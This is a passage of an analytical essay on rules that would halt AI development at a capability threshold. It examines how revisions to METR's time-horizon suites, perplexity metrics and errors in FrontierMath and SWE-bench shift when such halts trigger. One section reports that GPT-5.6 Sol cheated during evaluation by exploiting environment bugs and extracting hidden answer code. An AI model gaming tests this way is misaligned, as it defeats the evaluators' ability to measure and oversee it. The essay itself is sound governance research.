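# Fixed or revisable tests in rules that halt AI development at a capability threshold

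## How a halt rule depends on the test behind it

A halt trigger is a rule that requires the training or deployment of an AI model to stop once a stated condition holds. The condition can be an amount of computing power, a serious accident, a regulator's finding or a measured capability. For a measured capability, evaluators give the model a test suite, which is a set of tasks with scoring rules, and work stops if the score reaches the threshold, a number written into the halt trigger.

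As of early December 2026, no law, treaty or company policy is known to halt AI development on a test score alone, but proposals that point that way have multiplied. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes "pacing" as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out principles on 30 November for a law on the most advanced models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), he would rather block models above certain capability thresholds, unless safety has improved to match, than cap computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he gives no values. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called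 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Whoever enforces such a limit will need a way to tell how capable a model is.

### Why supporters want the rule fixed in advance

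A developer has the most to lose by stopping when it learns that its newest model has a dangerous ability. It has already paid for the training run, investors expect a product, and competitors are close behind. Supporters of halt triggers want companies or legislatures to set the conditions for halting before developers face this pressure to continue.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected in *Coordinated pausing* that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. They thought that if a highly profitable model appeared during a pause, companies might break commitments that only their reputation protects. They pointed to Google, which announced after the release of ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. A more recent case supports their point about cost. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises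 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and said this had a "real competitive cost". But OpenAI paused despite that cost, and without a numerical trigger requiring it to.

The evidence for the scheme's benefits is otherwise thin, and Alaga and Schuett admit that they argue mainly from abstract plausibility. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that AI labs should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But "sufficiently" leaves open how dangerous the capabilities must be, which a halt rule has to specify.

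Fixing the test early also reduces flexibility. Alaga and Schuett credit purely voluntary pausing with flexibility because developers can continue if their models prove less dangerous than expected, or do more than pause if they prove worse. A power to revise the test later restores some of the flexibility lost by committing in advance.

### Who chooses the tests in Coordinated Pausing

The scheme has five steps. It begins with evaluations of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. A model fails if it shows such a capability. Its developer then stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research. Other developers then receive notice and do the same. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards. Work resumes only once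 the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett would consider setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold, perhaps with more demanding and more varied evaluations.

Alaga and Schuett do not say at what point a model fails an evaluation. They think the danger threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also think evaluators must not miss dangerous models, and they leave open how to balance the two. They are more definite about who would be in charge of the evaluations in each of four versions of the scheme.

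| Version | What makes developers pause | Who creates, maintains and runs the evaluations | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Developers, third parties or both | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | An auditor | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's agreement with the same auditor | The auditor, with input from developers | The auditor |
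| Required pausing | Law | An auditor | The regulator |

Under voluntary pausing, a developer may write and run the test for its own model. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers could, intentionally or not, run evaluations in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold, and they prefer any of the other versions. Under a pausing agreement, developers use an outside auditor, but they negotiate the contract and commission the auditor themselves.

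They find the mutual auditor particularly promising. One auditor would serve all the participating companies, develop and update the evaluations, and decide when a pause ends. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that seemed able to do this, ARC Evals (now METR). They expected companies to hesitate to give one auditor so much power, especially if it had to make subjective judgments.

Alaga and Schuett describe legally required pausing as the only version in which a democratically legitimate actor takes part in the pausing decision. The regulator enforces the pause and decides when it ends, but an outside auditor still creates and maintains the evaluations. A legislature would therefore impose the duty to pause without writing the test that triggers it.

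Alaga and Schuett consider the auditor's routine updates to the evaluations a strength, because updating would keep the evaluations close to the state of the art. They also recognize that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that a lagging one could do so to catch up. An update to the evaluations could serve either purpose, or help a company avoid a pause. None of the five steps provides for converting the threshold when the auditor replaces the evaluations.

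### The rule as a formula

One line captures a halt trigger based on a score:

halt if S(m, v) ≥ T

Here *m* is the model, *v* is the test version, S(*m*, *v*) is *m*'s score on *v*, and T is the threshold. The halt depends as much on *v* as on T, though public debate will tend to focus on T because it is the number in the rule. A test version has several parts that someone can revise.

A test consists of tasks, scoring rules, a harness and a statistical method. The scoring rules determine what counts as success, for instance whether half a solution earns half a mark, or whether a model gets one attempt or the best of ten. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory during the test, and a better harness can raise a model's score without any retraining. The statistical method turns raw results into the figure that evaluators compare with the threshold,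 T. Suppose T is 60 and a model scores 62, with a margin of error of four points either way. The rule triggers a halt if evaluators use the central estimate, but not if they use the lower end of the range, which is 58.

Two invented examples show how far revising the test can move the trigger. Both use a 60% threshold and start with a suite of 100 equally weighted tasks.

Suppose a rule halts development when a model solves at least 60 tasks in a suite of 100. Every model now solves the same 20 tasks, so the maintainers replace them with 20 that no model can solve, because the old ones no longer help to tell models apart. A model that used to solve 60 tasks now solves 40. To reach 60 again, it must solve 60 of the 80 tasks that stayed in the suite. A model that can do that would have scored 80 on the old suite, since it would also have solved the 20 easy tasks. The rule's threshold is still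 60, but models with old scores from 60 to 79 no longer trigger the halt.

Suppose that 20 of the original suite's 100 tasks were broken because errors in the scoring program made every answer fail. The maintainers find the errors and delete those tasks. A model that had solved 50 of 100 tasks has now solved 50 of 80, so its score rises from 50% to 62.5%. This triggers the halt, even though the model has had no further training and has gained no new abilities.

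Suppose the maintainers replace *v* with a new version *v′*, and each old score *s* becomes a new score *f*(*s*), with higher old scores always becoming higher new ones. A model then reaches T on *v′* exactly when its old score was at least *f*⁻¹(T), the old score that converts into T. Changing the version therefore has the same effect as keeping *v* and changing the threshold from T to *f*⁻¹(T). When the maintainers replace the easy tasks, *f*(*s*) = *s* − 20, and the threshold in effect rises from 60 to 80. When they delete the broken tasks, *f*(*s*) = *s* × 100/80, and it in effect falls from 60 to 48.

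Real revisions are seldom this simple. If new tasks suit one developer's models better than another's, the trigger moves up for some companies and down for others, and no single new value of T reproduces the change. The conversion between old and new scores can also change over time. Once models begin to solve the twenty new tasks, 60 on the new suite no longer corresponds to 80 on the old. The effect of a revision also depends on how the rule states the threshold. If the rule had set it at 60 tasks instead of 60%, the model, with 50 correct answers, would have stayed below it after the broken tasks were deleted.

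The maintainers in these examples did nothing wrong, since a careful maintainer should delete tasks that nobody can solve. But an honest correction moves the trigger just as a self-interested one does. In 2026, METR revised its task suite, and models that had not changed received new scores. This was harmless because no halt depended on those scores.

Keeping a benchmark informative may steadily raise the capability at which a halt occurs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) represents a benchmark's validity mathematically as a weighted sum of its items' contributions. An item contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and less if it has leaked into training data or developers have optimised for it. As models improve, the easy items stop contributing, and maintainers have to add harder ones. This result follows from the paper's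 assumptions, but the pattern has precedents. For example, models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks, within eighteen months of its introduction. If a halt rule keeps its threshold T constant while the benchmark is maintained this way, each refresh raises the capability needed to trigger the halt, which could be postponed indefinitely if the benchmark keeps up with the best models.

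### A measure without tasks

One solution would be a measure that stays useful as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, in material held out from its training. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the inequality is reversed and the halt takes effect when perplexity falls to T or below.

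He gives the figures as logarithms. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which ones. He does not propose a value for the first limit.

Perplexity still depends on the dataset and the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, while other developers use other datasets, and he acknowledges that the choice of dataset is a difficulty for a shared metric. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the tokenizer matters too. Log-perplexity is the average prediction error per token. Suppose a model's prediction errors on a text add up to 700. If its tokenizer cuts the text into 1,000 tokens, the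 average is 0.70. A second model that predicts the whole text equally well, but whose tokenizer cuts it into 875 longer tokens, scores 0.80. A limit of 0.75 would stop one model and let the other through.

Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change, which came with GPT-4o. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and he still considers the metric highly useful.

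A larger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scores about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Otherwise, he concludes, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, and a limit on perplexity alone would not have detected that progress. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but those again depend on tasks, scoring rules and harnesses.

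### Three designs and hidden authority

Legislators and companies can deal with revision in three ways. They can write a frozen version of the test into the rule, specifying its exact state, including its harness and statistical method, so that nobody can change the test without changing the rule. They can require an update or a review at set intervals. Or they can create an amendment power, which lets a named body change the test, the threshold or both when it sees a need. Amodei's qualified agency would hold an amendment power over the thresholds.

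METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the existing safety policies of twelve companies that develop AI. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development, mostly for cases in which safeguards fall short. All twelve provide for updating the policy itself.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces part of one developer's policy that comes close to a rule halting development at a capability threshold. If the developer's models exceed certain benchmark thresholds before it has adequate evaluations for dangerous capabilities, it will halt further development until those evaluations are ready. Whether the halt applies therefore depends on both the models' scores and when the developer's own evaluations count as adequate.

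Hidden authority is the power to change when a rule takes effect without changing its stated threshold. The maintainers in the two invented examples had this power, whether or not they wanted it. A frozen test leaves the least room for it, provided that the drafters froze everything. If they specified the tasks but forgot the harness, whoever builds the harness has the power. But a frozen test also keeps its errors and becomes less able to measure better models, as would have happened with FrontierMath and SWE-bench, two widely used AI benchmarks, if they had not been corrected. If the test is revised on a timetable, outsiders know when it will change but may know little about the effect. If a rule gives a specific body the power to amend it, outsiders know who holds that power, but if that body can also alter the test, its decisions may look like technical maintenance.

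Secrecy makes changes to a test harder for outsiders to see. Alaga and Schuett suggest private datasets and some secrecy about methods to stop developers from training their models to pass. Esposito and Zhang write that control over benchmarks "creates epistemic power over the narrative of AI progress", and they recommend protecting the test items but keeping the procedures open. Outsiders could not then inspect a replaced or deleted task. They could still see how the change affected the trigger if the maintainers had to score the same models on the old and new versions and publish both results. For the deleted tasks, the maintainers would only need to report that the model that scored 50 on the old version scores 62.5 on the new one.

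## METR's task suite: new scores for unchanged models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) revised its task suite in January 2026, and the revision shows how far changing a test can move a threshold whose wording stays the same. METR reran a number of older models and published their old and new scores side by side.

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits because it helps test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score on its chart, but they would have reason to want a low score if a high one could halt their work.

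### From passes and failures to a number of hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

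METR finds the length of a task by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

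METR then assumes that a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, and *t* is how long the task takes a human. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The model's slope β sets how quickly its probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

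The same formula can be written as *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). A model with a 50% horizon (*h*) of four hours and a slope (β) of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task. With a slope of 2, the chances are 94% and 6%. Both models have the same 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is one hour for the first and two hours for the second. A halt rule therefore has to name the success rate as well as the number of hours.

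METR typically gives a model six or eight attempts at each task, then finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Closely related tasks form a family, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

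In the halt formula's terms, *h* is the score S(*m*, *v*). The version *v* includes the tasks, the human times, the harness, the curve and the treatment of cheating, and METR revised or re-examined each of these in 2026.

### The January 2026 revision

The old suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, and its replacement, TH1.1, has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 received a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. The 102 tasks that carried over unchanged make up less than half of the new suite.

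METR generally removed or rewrote tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or models could easily pass them without doing the intended work. The added tasks came from HCAST, a collection METR had already drawn on, and had since passed METR's quality checks. They also helped METR measure stronger models, since the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. At the same time, it switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

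The scores of four models show how uneven the effect was. The values are 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

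METR says the new values generally lie within the old confidence intervals, though GPT-4 1106's new score is just below its old interval. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software.

Because the older models' scores fell and the newer models' scores rose, progress now looked faster. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days under TH1 but every 131 days under TH1.1. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR reused its old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

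METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considers the better suite worth a slight change in the quantity it estimates. That is sensible for a research organisation, whose readers can consult both versions. But a halt threshold is set in terms of that same quantity, and a slight change in it can shift the date when models reach the threshold by several months.

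### What the new scores would have done to a halt

Suppose a rule halts development when METR's central estimate of a model's 50% horizon reaches two hours. Under TH1, the first model in METR's comparison table to cross that threshold is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Under TH1.1, it is o3, which OpenAI released 113 days earlier, on 16 April. If the threshold is three hours, the first model to cross it under TH1 is Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November. Under TH1.1, it is GPT-5, released 109 days earlier.

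These dates are hypothetical, since METR did not publish TH1.1 until 29 January 2026. On that day, o3 would have crossed the two-hour line nine months after its release, and GPT-5 would have crossed the three-hour line almost six months after its release. A rule would have to state whether a new score applies to an old model. If it does, the maintainers can put a product in breach overnight. Otherwise, two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the line because of when METR tested them.

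The revision can also be expressed as a change in the threshold. On TH1.1, two hours falls between the scores of Claude Opus 4 (101 minutes) and o3 (121 minutes), which had scored 86 and 94 minutes on TH1. A two-hour rule that switched to TH1.1 would therefore in effect have become a rule of about an hour and a half on the TH1 scale. A three-hour threshold would have dropped to somewhere between 94 and 138 minutes on that scale. At the bottom of the scale, the switch would have raised the threshold instead. GPT-4 1106 would have set off a five-minute trigger under TH1 but not under TH1.1.

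The confidence intervals make the crossings seem even less certain. The TH1.1 interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, so the data are compatible with a true horizon well under two hours. GPT-5's interval under TH1, from 68 to 281 minutes, contains both thresholds. o3 crosses the two-hour threshold by only one minute. In a separate comparison of the two software systems, METR ran o3 on the new tasks and got 119 minutes with Inspect and 116 with Vivaria. If the main table had used either figure, o3 would have stayed below the threshold and the 113 days would have disappeared.

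A cautious legislature might count a model as over the threshold only when the lower end of its interval exceeds it. With the threshold set at two hours, no model would trigger a halt on TH1, where even Opus 4.5 has a lower end of 110 minutes. On TH1.1, the lower end for Opus 4.5 is 170 minutes, which would trigger the halt, while the lower end for GPT-5 is three minutes short of the threshold. Much of this change comes from better measurement. With more long tasks in the suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Under such a rule, maintainers could trigger a halt just by measuring more precisely.

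Old scores can also stay published after a revision. A version of METR's current measurements page that included updates from May 2026 charted the TH1.1 scores, but its FAQ still listed GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, roughly the TH1 figure. If a rule had set a three-hour limit on "METR's time horizon" without naming a version, a court would have had to choose between the two scores.

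### Changing the calculation and keeping the tasks

On 3 March 2026 METR revised its scores again, without changing any tasks, after finding a mistake in its statistical model. The calculation included a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, β, which pulled the slope toward zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

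A 20% reduction takes a model from 12 hours to 9.6. A regulator that had halted work on that model under a ten-hour rule would have had to decide whether to lift the halt because an error in a formula had been corrected. The correction lowered recent models' scores, whereas the January revision had raised them. METR announced both changes, and both were improvements.

The statistical method had become so important because the suite was close to saturation, meaning that leading models scored too near the maximum for the test to distinguish them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model solves and tasks it fails to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to bound its score from above.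 The central estimate for the model was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Her colleague David Rein wrote of the same result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Because there are so few hard tasks, the choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizons. METR tried about ten alternatives to its standard method, including curves that allow for occasional mistakes on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. With the same test results, a rule based on the 50% horizon would then halt development later, and one based on the 80% horizon would halt it sooner. One alternative,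 which gives all models the same slope, predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, so METR would have had a respectable scientific reason to adopt it.

The standard method can also lower a model's score when the model improves, which is a problem for any halt based on it. METR took the results of Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The hypothetical model was at least as good on every task and better on some, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which extends it toward longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Under a rule that halts development at a ten-hour horizon, a developer could therefore avoid a halt by making its model more reliable on easy tasks.

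A model's score also depends on which tasks are counted. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, so a model could have seen those tasks or their answers in its training data (contamination). Excluding them would be a normal precaution. Doing so changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 would therefore exceed a limit of eight working hours only if the public tasks were counted.

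Nearly all of that gap comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine-learning research. On two of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one and had succeeded in a quarter of its attempts on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of optimisation work. METR suspects the gap shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, removing them would hide a real ability and postpone the halt.

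METR also has discretion in how it calculates human times. In a note on the method's limits, METR estimates that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would make measured times about 25% longer. It also ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A 28% increase would have raised o3's old TH1 score from 94 minutes to 120.

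ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much steadier, with changes of less than 10% in every variation. An error that lengthens all tasks by the same proportion raises every model's horizon by that proportion too, so the doubling time doesn't change. This is reassuring for forecasters, who mostly want to know the trend, but a halt rule depends on the level of the horizon, which is the less reliable measurement.

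### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and obtained three very different horizons from a single set of runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

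| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the last value is nearly seven full-time working weeks. Its interval is very wide because discarding the attempts leaves METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

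A halt at 40 hours would take effect under two of these treatments but not under the standard one. The standard treatment is defensible because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the work. But it also gives a model inclined to cheat a lower score, which makes a halt less likely, even though breaking into a test environment is itself a capability that a safety rule might be expected to cover. Drafters can specify in advance how to score cheating, but it is harder to specify which attempts count as cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide on each flagged run. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

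METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A rule with a numerical trigger would need to cover cases like this, where the evaluator can judge the model but will not vouch for a numerical score. It would also need to give the evaluator the right to publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

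### Longer tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from its next suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present the results as evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research, and warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

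Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and have no uncertainty intervals, so they are more useful as an indication of scale than for comparison with the TH1.1 scores.

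Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one exercise they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A threshold based on many such tasks would halt development later than one based on programming problems, and the difference would reflect a decision about which abilities are dangerous.

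Open-ended tasks also make a test harder to freeze. A rule can fix the text of a task and the program that checks the answer. But when METR's staff decide whether a model's work is useful, their standards are part of the scoring, so a new staff member or a changed opinion changes the test even if no one edits a file. A legislature could name a panel and prescribe its instructions, but it could not keep the panel's judgment constant for years.

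With the move to TH2, a threshold set on TH1.1 carries over only if METR links the two suites by converting scores from one scale to the other, for instance by running the same models on both. A rule that refers to METR's horizon without naming a suite leaves that conversion to METR.

### A halt at two months

A proposal on an online forum would stop AI development once METR's 50% horizon passes two months. The threshold is a round number that is easy to picture, and METR already measures horizons. But no version of TH1.1 could have properly tested whether a model had passed two months, because METR says that none of the suite's tasks is over 30 hours long.

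A threshold stated in months needs a definition of a month. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so two months is 334 hours. Two months of calendar time, counting day and night, is about 1,460 hours, more than four times as long. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take almost eight months.

On the working-time definition, the threshold is 334 hours, which is eleven times the length of the longest task in TH1.1 and 21 times the 16 hours above which METR calls its measurements with that suite unreliable. The formula can still return such a value because the fitted curve extends beyond the data. If the curve has a slope of 1, a model that succeeds on 92% of 30-hour tasks has a horizon of 334 hours, while one that succeeds on 90% has a horizon of 270 hours. If the slope is 0.5, a success rate of 77% on the same tasks is enough for 334 hours.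 Passing a few more tasks, or assuming a different slope, would therefore decide whether the whole industry has to stop.

Forecasts of when the trigger would be reached also depend on the version of the suite. If the horizon grows from Claude Opus 4.5's score at the post-2023 rate, it reaches 334 hours around the end of August 2028 under TH1 and in mid-January 2028 under TH1.1. If the horizon starts at a working week at GPT-6 Astra's release and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 334 hours in about eleven months. These are simple extrapolations, and the trend could change. But a legislator who chose a two-month trigger because it seemed to leave plenty of time would have based that choice on a particular version of the suite.

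Measuring the threshold directly, instead of extrapolating to it, requires tasks that take people about two months, and some that take longer so that models can fail them. The proposal leaves others to write them. TH2's longer tasks meet part of this need, but METR creates such tasks after the number has been chosen, and their difficulty determines what level of capability the number represents.

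The first obstacle would be determining how long the tasks take humans. If METR asked three professionals to attempt one two-month task, they would need about 1,000 hours in total, and some of them might fail. Estimating takes less work, but METR compared its estimates with measured times and concluded that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A task estimated at two months could therefore easily take two weeks or eight months. Most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 already have estimated times, and even longer tasks probably would too.

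It is also unclear what counts as a two-month task for a single worker. All the tasks in the suite that METR's note discusses are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve other people. According to the note, there is "no right answer" to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone, because no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person. Task designers would have to choose whether to allow a manager's feedback. If they did, models would probably pass sooner, and the halt would come earlier.

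The choice of field matters even more. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. A model with a 334-hour horizon in software could thus have a horizon of three to eight hours on those tasks. The proposal presumably refers to METR's main chart, which covers software and research tasks, but METR decides what goes into it.

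METR decides which models to test and when. It says that its capacity is limited, that it may skip some releases, and that it publishes a horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. The version of its page updated in May 2026 listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.5 appeared on the chart on 19 December 2025, 25 days after its release. A two-month rule that relied on this chart would stop training only after the model that crossed the threshold was in use, and would not stop it at all if METR had not tested that model.

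## FrontierMath and SWE-bench: what happens when a test stays the same

METR's revisions gave new scores to models that had not changed. A legislature could prevent this by freezing the test in the rule, but the test would then keep any errors found later. The organisations behind two well-known benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified, later found serious errors in them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of bugs to fix in real software.

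### A saturated test has already triggered the halt

The usual complaint about fixed tests is that models outgrow them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, in September 2026. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, pass on advice from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Tier 4 met that standard, so it was not too easy at the start.

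Saturation makes it hard for researchers to rank the best models, but it does not disable a halt trigger. If the threshold is 60% and models now score 97%, the halt took effect when scores reached 60%. A saturated test fails to trigger a halt only if the threshold is above the highest score that models can reach.

Other faults in a frozen suite do more damage, and they don't all move the halt in the same direction.

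| What goes wrong | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|
| The suite measures a skill that proves harmless | Too early |
| A dangerous capability lies outside the suite | Too late, or never |
| Models saw tasks or answers in training (contamination) | Too early |
| Scoring errors reject correct answers | Too late, or never |
| Scoring errors accept wrong answers | Too early |
| All new models score near the maximum | None on its start, but the test cannot help decide when to end it |

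A test can also reward a different skill from the one its designers meant to measure. Epoch AI, the research nonprofit that runs FrontierMath, gives an example in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. If that answer had pushed the model's score over a threshold, a successful literature search would have helped trigger the halt.

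Gaps in coverage are more dangerous. All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, so a model could become much better at breaking into computer networks while its score stayed the same. Under a frozen rule, evaluators who noticed the gap could not add tasks to close it.

The last row of the table concerns what a low score can prove. If a model fails easy tasks in a dangerous field, evaluators have evidence that it is safe in that respect. Once every new model passes those tasks, they can no longer provide that evidence, and a regulator who wants to lift a halt must rely on other evidence, such as proof that the developer's safeguards work.

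### FrontierMath's errors put high thresholds out of reach

A model answers a FrontierMath problem by submitting a short Python program that returns the solution. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, so a model can wrongly lose a point if the problem or the stored answer contains a mistake. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives Epoch's original estimate that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

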